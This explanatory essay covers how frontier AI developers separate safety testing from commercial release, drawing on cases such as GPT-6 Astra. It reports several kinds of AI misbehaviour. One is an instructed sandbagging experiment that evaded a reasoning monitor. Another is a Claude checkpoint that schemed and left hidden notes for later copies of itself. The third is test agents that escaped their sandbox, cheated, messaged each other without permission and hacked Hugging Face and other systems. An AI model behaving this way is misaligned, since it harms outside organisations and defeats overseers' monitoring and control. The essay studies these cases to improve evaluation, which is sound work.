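# Separating Pre-Deployment Safety Evaluation from Commercial AI Releases

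## How a model gets from training to the public

Pre-deployment evaluation is the testing of an AI model for dangerous capabilities or behaviour before outsiders can use it. Companies that build frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time, do much of this testing themselves, usually in the weeks before a launch and on nearly the same model they are about to sell. But testing should find the worst a model can do, whether a user asks for it or the model does it unprompted, while a release should give users something useful and acceptably safe. Separating the two means keeping the needs of the launch from shaping the testing, which a company can do to very different degrees.

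The development of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, shows where testing and launch meet. OpenAI has since released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, whose system card the blogger thezvi reviews in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The older model is easier to follow because OpenAI published dated accounts of its development while the work was under way.

### From training to safety tests

A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of data. OpenAI trained Astra on diverse datasets, which it filtered partly to reduce personal information, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training adjusts the model towards whatever scored well. OpenAI uses this stage to teach its models to reason at length before they answer. Engineers save versions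 of the model, called checkpoints, at intervals throughout training. Each checkpoint is a working model that staff can run, copy, test or train further in another direction, so a company can test one version and sell another.

At this point, normally only the developer's own staff can access the model, and they don't learn much about its dangers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes in *Frontier Capability Assessments* that a benchmark score from an early checkpoint may mean little before fine-tuning. Developers can, however, continuously track how well the model predicts scientific or technical text during training, which gives them a rougher signal.

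Reinforcement learning and testing also carry risks, since the model may run code and use tools during both. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity evaluation compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In response, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It now requires automated monitoring of all reinforcement learning and all evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

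Further training then shapes the model's behaviour. OpenAI trained Astra on worked examples of its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. It also taught the model to refuse disallowed biological, chemical and cybersecurity requests, even when they come as jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a refusal. At this stage, staff learn how much usefulness the model loses with each gain in caution. On OpenAI's biology tests, Astra scored 0.998 for safe responses to the most severe requests, up from 0.943 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but 0.978 for not refusing harmless requests, down from 0.989.

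Safeguards are measures that limit harmful use or behaviour. They include refusal training and measures outside the model, such as filtering inputs and outputs and monitoring accounts. The product version is the model with the safeguards, instructions and tools that customers receive. A test version is one that the developer builds or makes available to find hazards rather than to serve customers, such as a helpful-only model, which follows instructions without refusing harmful ones.

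Outsiders first get access to a model during safety testing. Most are third-party evaluators, which test a developer's models or review its safety practices. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risks, received a pre-release checkpoint of Astra, a helpful-only checkpoint and two configurations with safeguards. Apollo Research, which looks for deception and sabotage, had three days with a near-final version. Apollo found that Astra's reasoning often mentioned being tested. Because of this and the short time, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about the model in either direction.

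The tests vary in how much work they take. In the simplest approach the Frontier Model Forum describes, a developer compares the new model's benchmark scores with those of a model it has already judged safe enough. If the comparison is inconclusive, testers can check whether the model removes a specific bottleneck to serious harm, such as a novice's lack of laboratory skill. They can also simulate a long stretch of an attack and measure how much better novices do with the model than without it.

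To test Astra's cybersecurity capabilities, OpenAI's experts had it attack a widely used, hardened browser without offering it any ideas. Astra had a working attack after 29 hours, but the build it attacked turned out to lack some of the released browser's protections. Adapting the attack to the official version took another 12 hours.

OpenAI measures such results against its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for risks of severe harm, which call for stronger safeguards at the "High" and "Critical" thresholds. On 7 August the company said that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, and it expanded testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, as Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). By 1 September, more evidence had shown that Astra met the Critical threshold, according to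 OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), because with the right tools and access it could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. No earlier OpenAI model had received that rating. The company treated Astra as High in biology and chemistry and below High in AI self-improvement.

### From internal use to general release

Internal deployment is the use of a model for real work inside the company that built it. It often begins before the public knows the model exists, and it can overlap with testing. OpenAI's framework required safeguards even at this stage because of Astra's abilities. The company required a set of behavioural tests before internal use, then allowed only restricted use for an initial period before more staff could use Astra as a coding agent. Automated monitors checked all work in which the model used tools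 and could alert people with the power to stop it.

At this stage the users are employees, and the developer learns how the model behaves with real code, credentials and ambiguous instructions. To estimate this behaviour in advance, OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff and had Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, produce the next step in a simulated workspace. Monitors flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's attempts and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. In one flagged case, Astra extracted a service's secret key to read messages without asking the user first. OpenAI treats the comparison more as a sign of risk inside the company than as a measure of safety outside it, because customers use the model differently.

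The developer then decides whether to release the model, although this decision and much of the preparation for it overlap with the tests. At OpenAI, staff write an internal report on the safeguards, the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides. The public sees a system card, which describes one model's tests and safeguards and is normally published at launch. Some developers also write periodic risk reports, which assess the risk from all their models, released or not, and need not be timed to any one launch.

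In a limited release, a developer gives access only to selected outsiders, or only to selected functions, before or instead of releasing the model to everyone. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September to a limited set of organisations in its Daybreak Access programme, with paying ChatGPT customers and outside developers to follow "in the coming days", as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Only a small group of testers could use the most advanced cybersecurity functions. On 5 November, a few vetted customers got access to GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI designed for discovering weaknesses in software and attacking them, and the company planned to extend it over the following weeks to all approved customers in the same access tier, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

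General release makes a model available to any customer who accepts the terms, but customers do not necessarily receive the model itself. *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, a framework from Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies and civil-society groups, distinguishes hosted access, where users reach a model only through the provider's interface, from open access, where anyone can obtain the model's weights (the numbers set during training). OpenAI released Astra through hosted access, so it can still tighten the model's safeguards or withdraw it. A developer that has published a model's weights cannot shut down the systems that others build with them.

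After general release, the developer watches a far larger and less predictable group of users. OpenAI runs a monitor on customers' use of Astra, modelled on the one it uses internally. The monitor checks the model's reasoning and actions as it works, and can pause or end a conversation when it detects a serious problem. It does not cover every interface, and OpenAI acknowledges that harm can occur before the monitor intervenes. The company also uses what it learns after release to design later tests. One of its safety evaluation sets consists of conversations representing difficult cases from the use of its products. Evaluation also continues after launch. On 22 September, OpenAI revised Astra's scores on a set of health tests because it had misconfigured the original runs.

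### Why one setup cannot serve both purposes

A test of biological knowledge shows the conflict. OpenAI gave Astra 60 multiple-choice questions about the hands-on and troubleshooting knowledge needed to create a biological threat. The company treats a score of 80%, the consensus result of human experts, as a sign of a worrying level of skill. Astra scored 63.33%, but it had declined to answer many of the questions or answered them only in part, as it was trained to do. When OpenAI counted all of those responses as correct, the score rose to 90%.

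The higher figure is an upper bound because it assumes that every answer Astra withheld would have been right. OpenAI also suspects that the test has become too easy to tell strong models apart. Even so, the gap is wide enough to reverse the result. Refusing such a question is a success for a product, but it prevents a test from measuring what the model knows.

Developers remove safeguards when they want to measure capability. SecureBio ran its capability tests on Astra with OpenAI's filters switched off, and OpenAI reports results from a helpful-only version for biological capabilities at the Critical level. Nobody could responsibly sell a model in that state, because every customer would get the help that the safeguards exist to withhold. A decision on release needs tests both with and without safeguards, since testing only without them would not show whether they work. SecureBio also tested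 a safeguarded configuration and found that it refused 82.9% of the requests it was supposed to refuse and allowed 95.3% of the harmless ones.

### The six parts of separation

A company that wants to keep testing apart from its launch has more to decide than which safeguards to switch off. Separation has six parts:

- Version: whether testers examine a test version, the product version or both.
- Place: whether the tests run on systems cut off from the internet and from the company's other work.
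- Schedule: whether testing has its own calendar or takes its deadline from the launch.
- Access: how much of the model, its safeguards and the company's records outsiders can examine, and for how long.
- Decision-maker: whether the people who judge the results and decide on release are independent of those who build and sell the model.
- Legal trigger: which event brings legal duties into force, for instance the first use inside the company or the first offer to the public.

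A company can separate some of these without separating the others. With Astra, OpenAI went furthest in separating versions, by giving testers checkpoints that it would never sell. After the Hugging Face incident, it also changed where it ran tests, strengthening isolation for work that runs untrusted code and tightening limits on internet access.

A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the launch had slipped by some weeks, first because of the pause after the incident and then because the company took extra time over safety. The company therefore delayed the launch for safety work, whereas the usual worry is that companies rush safety work to meet a launch date. Even so, the system card still came out on launch day, and Apollo still had only three days.

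Outside access has since widened. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the company's first embedded assessors. They are to evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring independently, under a protocol that includes a secure on-site environment.

OpenAI made the decision to release Astra entirely on its own. Established risk management separates gathering evidence from judging what is acceptable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) calls these steps risk analysis and risk evaluation. Different people can take charge of each step. For objectivity, the Frontier Model Forum recommends an appropriate separation of duties between the teams that assess a model and those that develop it, but both teams may still answer to the same executives. The legal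 trigger is the one part that lawmakers set, and a company can only choose when to cross it.

Two questions apply to each of the six. The first is how joining testing to the launch harms the tests. The second is how separating them harms the tests or the product. The tests may end up describing a model that nobody will use, and the product may reach its users later or with less relevant evidence behind it.

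## The version that is tested and the version that is sold

A developer needs tests both with and without safeguards before it decides on a release, so it has to prepare at least two versions of the same model.

### How a developer makes a test version

Testers first choose a checkpoint. An early one leaves time to change the training if the results are bad, but it may lack abilities that later training brings out. A late one is closer to the product, but by then the launch may be only days away. Anthropic uses both, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5. It tests several checkpoints during training, then bases its final judgement on the release candidate (the version it intends to sell) and the trend across the earlier checkpoints.

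Next, the developer removes the refusals. Developers often train a model to be useful and to refuse in the same stage, so there may be no earlier copy that is useful but hasn't yet learned to refuse. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that the developer must then build a helpful-only model for the tests. They did this with Meta's Llama 3 models, whose weights are public. After further training, the models refused far less often but answered about as many multiple-choice questions on hazardous chemistry correctly as before, because they already had the knowledge.

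Testers also switch off the filters around the model and check that the model no longer refuses requests. Meta described some of its cybersecurity tests of Llama 3.1 as "without guardrails", but Bowen and colleagues found that the models in those tests still refused some requests.

A helpful-only model is trained differently from the product, so it is not always the more capable of the two. OpenAI ran both versions of GPT-6 Astra on several biology tests. Astra scored 0.40 and its helpful-only version 0.35 on a test of predicting how single mutations change the function of a human protein. The helpful-only version did better on a test of predicting which bat coronaviruses could enter the cells of which mammals, scoring 0.45 to Astra's 0.42. All four scores were well below the provisional levels of concern, 0.60 and 0.75. OpenAI used the higher score as its result for the protein test.

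The third step is to give the model tools. A model that can only write text will look harmless in a hacking test, whatever it knows. For its expert-led cybersecurity tests, OpenAI gave Astra the target's source code, debuggers, web access and up to 64 subagents, which are other AI agents that work on parts of the task. For a test on engineered viruses, the model received 5,000 labelled genetic variants, a programming environment and web search, and then had to predict the properties of 1,100 more variants.

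Elicitation comes next. It uses prompting, tools or further training to bring out the most a model can do. The Frontier Model Forum lists some simpler techniques, such as putting worked examples in the prompt, asking the model to reason step by step and wording the same question in several ways. Repeated attempts also matter, because an attacker needs to succeed only once. ExploitBench, a test in which models turn known flaws in a browser component into working attacks, gives full credit for a flaw if any of five attempts takes control of the program.

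Testers can't know whether they have elicited everything a model can do. OpenAI describes its results as a lower bound, because better prompts, further training or longer runs might have produced more. A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. To test whether Astra could do this undetected, OpenAI instructed it to underperform, and Astra's accuracy on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told Astra to evade detection, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of them for GPT-5.6 Sol. The experiment didn't measure whether Astra would sandbag without being told to, but OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model that sandbagged covertly.

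Removing refusals does not stop a model from holding back, so developers check for that separately. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi reports that Anthropic checked an earlier Claude model by randomly sampling 1,000 test transcripts from two partly trained checkpoints, the final model, and a helpful-only version. Another Claude model graded each transcript for signs of refusal, deliberate inaccuracy, or low helpfulness. This kind of check can find a model that holds back clumsily, but OpenAI's evidence suggests it might miss one that does so skillfully.

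### What the product version adds

To make the product version, the developer trains the model to refuse harmful requests and adds several safeguards around it. For Astra, a fast classifier scans every conversation for biological, chemical or cybersecurity content. When it flags something, a second model trained on OpenAI's safety rules reads the response and blocks it if the risk is high. For riskier uses, another system monitors the model's internal activity as it writes. If that activity suggests that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the text until a separate check either clears or blocks it.

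Standing instructions are also part of the product. OpenAI gives Astra a policy on when to stop and ask the user before it sends a message or buys something. In simulated office work, its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, caused unintended harm such as unauthorised purchases or data leaks in 18.8% of tasks without the policy and 8.0% with it. Astra's rates were much closer, at 3.4% without it and 3.0% with it. Testing the older model without the policy would therefore have greatly overstated the harm its users would see.

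One model can also have more than one product version. Anthropic released a single model in two configurations. Claude Fable 5 is for general use and has added safeguards that block high-risk work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted, and its availability is limited. OpenAI adjusts Astra by account, and the model refuses a wider range of cybersecurity requests from users the company considers higher-risk. A refusal rate measured on one configuration can therefore be wrong for another.

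### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a developer gives its model 100 dangerous tasks. The helpful-only version completes 40 of them and the product version completes 2.

Someone who sees only the 2 completed tasks can't tell whether the model was unable to do the other 98 or could have done many of them but refused. Suppose a second developer's product also completes 2 tasks, but its helpful-only version completes only 3. The two products look equally safe, but if someone bypasses every safeguard, the first model will complete 40 dangerous tasks and the second only 3.

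Someone who sees only the 40 knows the hazard (the harm the model could help cause) but not the exposure (how much of that help customers can get). The 40 would be the same whether the safeguards stopped nearly everything or nothing. With both figures, and assuming the 2 tasks are among the 40, the developer can calculate that its safeguards stopped 38 of the 40 tasks the model could do, or 95%.

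Both figures may still be too low, since better elicitation might raise the 40 and more determined attackers might raise the 2. If a safeguard has a 98% chance of blocking each attempt, independently of the others, someone who tries 50 times has about a 64% chance (1 − 0.98⁵⁰) of getting through at least once. Real attackers learn from their failures, which raises that chance, but the company may close their accounts long before the fiftieth attempt.

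Some real gaps are larger than the hypothetical one. Under the normal safeguards, Astra completed 2.4% of OpenAI's tasks on writing proof-of-concept attacks for software flaws, but it completed 92% in Daybreak Blue, a configuration for authorised security work. Almost all of the difference came from what each configuration allowed.

Bowen and colleagues recommend what a developer should do for each combination of results. If a model has dangerous capabilities but reliably refuses harmful requests, the company may be able to offer it through a controlled interface, but should not publish its weights and should guard them against theft. A model that can do little harm but rarely refuses may be safe to release, although the company needs better safeguards before it builds a stronger model. If a model has dangerous capabilities and rarely refuses, the company should not deploy it in any form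 until it has fixed the safeguards. Publishing the weights is likely to be safe only if the model can do little harm and reliably refuses, and even then the tests may have missed something.

### The 2025 review of company practice

In March 2025, Bowen and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI published a paper examining the public safety reports of six companies. They recorded whether each company had tested its models before applying safety measures ("pre-mitigation"), after applying them ("post-mitigation"), or both. Few developers reported both results at the time. Pre-mitigation evaluations can be run on a helpful-only model, and post-mitigation evaluations on a product version.

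Only OpenAI had reported detailed results both with and without safety measures, for its o1 model. Google had tested Gemini 1.5 only with safety measures in place. It noted that the model refused more often than its predecessors but did not say how often. Anthropic had tested "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 for help with weapons, but it did not define the term or report how well the finished models refused. Meta had publicly described its weapons tests on Llama 3.1 in one sentence, which did not make clear which version it had tested. Alibaba had published a brief check of how often its model complied with harmful requests, and DeepSeek had published no safety evaluation.

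In July 2025 the same researchers summarised the paper in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, where they also noted that OpenAI had been less open about o3, a newer model. The company had rated o3 a medium risk and released it in a product, promising to publish the system card later. So even the developer with the best record did not always report its tests by launch.

The researchers then tried the two-figure method on four models. Since they had no helpful-only versions, they estimated each model's knowledge from about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions, mild enough that the models almost never refused. To measure compliance, they used GPT-4o to rewrite the questions as open-ended requests like those someone building a chemical weapon might make, and kept the 39 that a safety classifier rated unsafe.

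| Model | Chemistry questions answered correctly | Dangerous requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% |

GPT-4o and o1 scored about the same on knowledge, but GPT-4o complied with requests several times as often. A test of knowledge alone would have missed this difference, and a test of refusals alone would have put o1 level with two models that scored lower on knowledge. The study can't show how dangerous any of the four models was, because it used only 39 requests and answering a multiple-choice question is much easier than making a weapon. The conclusions also depend on the threshold, as Bowen and colleagues acknowledge. If a score of 60% on the chemistry questions counts as too high, GPT-4o and o1 are both a concern, but if the limit is 80%, all four models pass.

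### Which versions developers test in 2026

By 2026, the leading system cards covered more versions. Unless otherwise noted, the results in Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 come from the final checkpoint with safeguards. In a test of whether the model could run a political influence campaign by itself, the helpful-only version was far from capable enough, and the fully trained model refused the tasks. Anthropic therefore had evidence of both inability and refusal, which it had not offered for Claude 3.5.

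OpenAI's tests of Astra used different versions for different questions.

| Purpose of the test | Version tested | Treatment of refusals and safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Help for novices with known biological threats | Astra with its refusal training | OpenAI gave the score twice, once counting every refusal as a correct answer |
| Help for experts with new biological threats | Astra and, in most tests, a helpful-only version | The helpful-only version did not refuse |
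| Resistance to a fixed set of jailbreaks | Astra with its refusal training | Filters off |
| Search for new jailbreaks | Astra together with its safeguards | Filters on |
| Respect for warnings and access limits | Astra with its normal training | Outside safeguards off |
| Resistance to malicious instructions hidden in files or web pages, tested by the security company Gray Swan | A checkpoint with safeguards enabled | Safeguards on |

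As the top row of the table shows, OpenAI had a helpful-only version but reports only a range for the novice tests, based on two assumptions about refusals. In the 60-question test of hands-on knowledge, Astra gave 38 correct answers and 6 wrong ones, and withheld 16. Its score is 63.33% if the withheld answers count as wrong and 90% if they count as correct. SecureBio leaves refused questions out, which would give Astra 38 of 44, or 86%. But this assumes that the withheld questions were no harder than the others, which testers can't know without a model that answers them. The uncertainty did not affect the release, because OpenAI already treated Astra as High in biology, but it would matter for a model near the threshold.

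SecureBio did use the helpful-only version for practical tasks that the product might refuse. One required the model to rebuild biological AI systems from published papers, and Astra's version reached 83% of the published performance, compared with 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Another measured how well a model could help someone get a dangerous order past a DNA supplier's screening. Astra's version scored 0.728, almost the same as the predecessor's 0.726. One of Astra's answers was the first to earn full marks, although the reviewers doubted that the plan would work reliably.

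### From the tested checkpoint to the final model

Training often continues after outsiders have tested a checkpoint. The best-known case of a bad result at this stage is in Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4. Apollo Research, the evaluator that later tested Astra, examined an early checkpoint in scenarios where deception would help it reach its goal. The checkpoint deceived and schemed more than any frontier model Apollo had studied before. In some runs it tried to write self-spreading malicious code, forged legal documents or left hidden notes for later copies of itself. Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed in practice, but the checkpoint deceived and schemed so often that Apollo advised against deploying it, inside Anthropic or outside.

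Anthropic did not release that checkpoint. It had found that early versions of the model followed harmful instructions from the operator far too readily, and it traced part of the problem to training examples it had left out by mistake. The company added them, continued training, and concluded from its own tests of later versions that it had largely fixed the problem.

Apollo warned Anthropic early enough for it to act. But because Apollo tested an early version, its advice applied to a model that no customer would use. The public had to rely mainly on Anthropic for evidence that the released model was better. Repeating Apollo's tests on the final version would have been the natural way to check.

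An early checkpoint can also mislead testers about capability. In one of OpenAI's biology tests, a model had to identify which of five designed proteins would bind to a target, without being told how many would. Some interim checkpoints of Astra worked out that exactly one protein was always correct, because the name of a setting in the test environment included "single_true". The final Astra scored zero. OpenAI is retiring the test, partly because the setting's name gave this clue.

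### When a result carries over

Whether a test result still holds for a later version depends on what the developer changed and what the test measured. If only the filters are new, tests of the bare model remain valid, but testers have to attack the whole product again. If the developer has added safety training, the model has probably kept its knowledge, as Llama 3 did when Bowen and colleagues trained out its refusals. Its refusals and behaviour need new tests, since the examples missing from Claude Opus 4's training data show how much one part of that data can change them. If the developer has trained the model further in coding or science, its capabilities need new tests too.

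New tools or functions can have the same effect as new training. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to consider separate tests when a model gains an ability such as using a computer or reasoning at length, even if the model scores lower than older ones on standard benchmarks. Experts should first judge whether the ability changes what an attacker could do, because some commercially useful functions make little difference to attackers.

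If an early checkpoint can carry out a dangerous task, the developer should assume that the final model can too, because later training usually adds ability. For the same reason, the final model may succeed at a task that the checkpoint failed. Behaviour is less predictable than ability and can get better or worse between checkpoints, so the developer should not assume that a good or bad result will hold for the final model.

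Developers also carry results over from one model to the next by comparing a new model with one they have already judged safe enough. The Frontier Model Forum accepts this argument when the new model is weaker, and also when it is about as capable as a model that particular safeguards made safe, provided that the developer applies similar safeguards. Anthropic relied on a comparison of this kind for Claude Opus 5. The model matched or slightly beat Claude Mythos 5 on automated tests of chemical and biological knowledge, but other evidence suggested that Mythos 5 was still stronger in this field. Since Anthropic had judged that Mythos 5 could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon, it concluded that Opus 5 could not either.

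Such comparisons save work. For a model that does not advance the frontier, Anthropic may skip its most laborious tests, such as trials that measure how much a model helps people with a task. But any mistake in assessing the older model also affects the assessment of the newer one, and a developer that relies on a string of comparisons may end up with a model very different from the last one it tested thoroughly. Safeguards carry over less easily than capability results. OpenAI has to train and tune separate classifiers to monitor each model's internal activity, because the patterns of activity differ between models.

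Even a small update can justify a broad set of new tests. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1, an update to Claude Opus 4, its addendum to the system card covered the model's behaviour, its tendency to cheat on tasks, and its abilities in biology, cybersecurity and autonomous work. Models can also change after launch. In Astra's system card, OpenAI warns that its scores for older models may come from later versions than those it tested at release.

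### Do tests without safeguards overstate the danger?

A developer might object that nobody will buy the helpful-only model, so its scores exaggerate the danger of the product. Testers may also give the model source code, dozens of subagents and many attempts, which most customers would not have. Bowen and colleagues discuss a more careful version of this objection, based on a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe for a particular use. A developer can make that case by showing either that the model is incapable of serious harm or that the product reliably refuses to help with it. On this view, once the refusals have proved reliable, testing the model without them adds nothing to the decision.

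The reply is that people can find ways round refusals. OpenAI expects that any model of this type probably has some universal jailbreaks, which work on many different forbidden requests. Its automated search found new ones that got Astra to help with cyberattacks, and the company then added defences against them. Part of that search used an estimated 200,000 hours of computing on specialised chips, and the attackers could read the model's reasoning and the internal safety rules. Outsiders have neither advantage, so the search tested the safeguards harder than most real attacks would, but it can't show that OpenAI found every weakness.

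Someone who steals a model's weights gets it without the filters and account monitoring, and can remove the refusals with further training instead of a jailbreak. Customers can sometimes remove the refusals without stealing the weights. When Bowen and colleagues wrote their paper, Google let customers of its Vertex AI service train Gemini 1.5 further without restricting the data they used, which made the safeguards easy to remove. If a model's weights are public, anyone can remove its refusals, so the result for the helpful-only version is the better guide to the risk.

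The objection is right about how to read the scores. The 40 in the invented example is not the number of dangerous tasks a customer can complete, so a company that published it alone would make the product sound worse than it is. Reporting the 2 beside it solves that problem. Leaving out the 40 would make it harder to decide how well to protect the weights and whether to publish them, and to judge how much depends on the safeguards.

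A stronger objection is that making a helpful-only test version creates a danger, because anyone who steals it is spared the work of removing the refusals. The risk grows when the developer lends it to outsiders. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, warn that a malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only version to plan a real cyberattack. They still recommend allowing this access, with controls such as temporary accounts, records of what each tester does, and interfaces that let evaluators study a model without receiving its weights. OpenAI encrypts Astra's checkpoints and limits who can reach them. Those measures protect the test version from theft, but the model itself may be running attacks during a test with its safeguards off.

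## Accidents in testing and risks from internal use

A company can endanger the public with an AI model it hasn't released. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, a January 2025 essay by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, explains why testing a model just before launch can be too late. At the time, the safety policies of OpenAI and Google DeepMind focused on such tests, as had METR's own earlier work. This approach suits products like cars and children's toys, which mainly endanger the customer, but METR argued that a company can put the public at risk simply by possessing a powerful AI model or using it privately.

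### Dangers that come before a launch

Thieves could steal the model's weights before it has any customers. Pre-deployment tests do little to prevent this, and the danger is hard to remove. A company can end the risk from internal use by telling its staff to stop using the model, but someone could still steal the weights even if the company never runs the model again.

Employees could misuse the model for ideological or practical reasons. A test can't prevent that if they are already using the model. METR thought the public would probably not want a few people to decide in secret how to use extremely powerful systems.

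The model itself can be a danger too, because AI agents may pursue goals nobody gave them. METR warned that such agents could sabotage research at the company using them, copy their weights to outside computers or persuade people to help them. Some of this could happen during training, before there is a finished model to test.

METR still considered pre-deployment tests necessary, since they can prevent a good deal of harm by customers, but it wanted companies to act earlier. It recommended that they forecast a model's capabilities before training it, and at the very least test it for dangerous capabilities before most of their staff use it. It also wanted them to secure one model's weights before building a more powerful model, and to monitor what employees and agents do with the models they have. METR asked companies to publish their rules for deciding when to scale up, and to protect whistleblowers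 better. It accepted that openness can increase the risk of theft, because thieves are less likely to go after a model they don't know about.

The essay compared AI with dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, which need strict security long before deployment. It cited no accident with an unreleased AI model. Several followed in 2026, and most involved the model's own conduct. In April, an unauthorised group also gained access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos on the day the company announced it, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on a software developer's blog. That is less serious than theft, since a company can cut off access but can't recall stolen weights.

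### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 while taking a test called ExploitGym. Each of its 898 tasks requires a model to exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI wanted to find the most its models could do in a cyberattack, so that it could choose suitable safeguards for its products. It therefore ran the test without the classifiers that block high-risk cyber activity for customers, and with models that refused fewer cybersecurity requests, as OpenAI (2026) explained in its first account on 21 July.

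GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models in the test, but most of the attack came from agents running on a research prototype of comparable scale. OpenAI had begun training the prototype and several other research models in May and June, with no intention of releasing them. A week after its first account, the company added that no model it planned to release soon had taken part in exploiting Hugging Face. This supports METR's argument, because a safety check tied to launch would never have covered the prototype.

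The agents got out of the test environment and looked for the answers elsewhere, mainly when working on tasks that may have had no solution. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. The agents rarely gave up, and those that reasoned longest took the greatest risks.

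Most of them had already got the answer by cheating. They kept attacking Hugging Face because public material about ExploitGym indicated that a grader would also check how they had found the answer. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this, so the attack did not raise their scores.

The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took full control of one. They obtained a limited amount of private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. GPT-5.6 Sol agents copied some private test data into a public dataset. The agents also used four accounts on other online services and gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data or its products.

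OpenAI had several chances to notice earlier. On 12 May an agent in a training run left a note for other agents, although the company had not allowed them to communicate. In late May an OpenAI team saw agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not know how significant this was. They had the damage repaired, and the tests resumed. OpenAI's security monitoring raised the decisive alarm on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face told the public about the break-in and 68 days after the first note.

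According to CyberScoop, OpenAI's technical report describes the incident as a failure of alignment (making a model behave as its developers intend) as much as of security. During one training run that contributed to the prototype, agents probed the limits of their tools and searched for hidden files increasingly often. Training then rewarded this behaviour, and OpenAI thinks this may have led the model to act similarly in the cybersecurity test. The product safeguards might have blocked the attack, but they would not have removed the tendencies that led to it.

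OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the prototype and stopped its researchers from using it. It also tightened access to model weights, in addition to the training halt, the stronger isolation and the extra monitoring.

METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published a 91-page analysis of the agents' behaviour. OpenAI had asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period includes the attack on Hugging Face but leaves out the training in May and June, when the behaviour first appeared, and most of the week in which the agents turned back to OpenAI's own network. The public depends on OpenAI's account for those periods.

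Also in July, OpenAI described a model that uploaded its work to GitHub, a public site for sharing code, despite restrictions on outside access. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task. OpenAI concluded that when a model works for hours or days, a monitor can no longer rely on checking one action at a time, because individual actions may not show where the work is heading.

### Accidents at other developers

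Within two months of OpenAI's announcement, three other large developers disclosed break-ins, all of which happened during tests. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* (2026) lists them with their dates. On 30 July, Anthropic announced that Claude had hacked three organisations, which it did not name. Its staff had found the cases by reviewing 141,000 evaluation runs.

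On 5 August Meta disclosed that its Muse model had hacked another company. The security firm Irregular had been testing the model's cybersecurity skills, and a configuration mistake gave the model access to the internet. On 18 September, after an inquiry by the *Wall Street Journal*, Google disclosed that Gemini had broken into three companies in May, also during a test of its cybersecurity capabilities.

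Anthropic's review shows that such events can be rare relative to the amount of testing. If each of the three break-ins came from a single run, the rate was one per 47,000 runs. At that rate, a developer doing 10,000 similar runs would have about a 19% chance of seeing at least one break-in. A few thousand runs without a break-in are therefore weak evidence that a test environment is safe, and a large developer may soon exceed that number.

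Outsiders may also be unable to tell who is running a test that reaches their systems. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion before it knew that OpenAI's agents were responsible. In September the research lab Transluce reported that AI agents had tried to hack a Canadian government website. Their tactics resembled those of OpenAI's agents, but Transluce did not confidently attribute the attempts to OpenAI.

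Moving the tests to another organisation does not remove the risk, as the Meta case shows, because someone still has to configure the environment correctly. Better isolation helps, but it has drawbacks. OpenAI accepted slower research while it closed the gaps in its systems. A model cut off from the internet also can't show everything it would do with a connection, which real attackers have. Testers can simulate the internet inside a closed system, but the results then depend on how good the simulation is and whether the model detects it.

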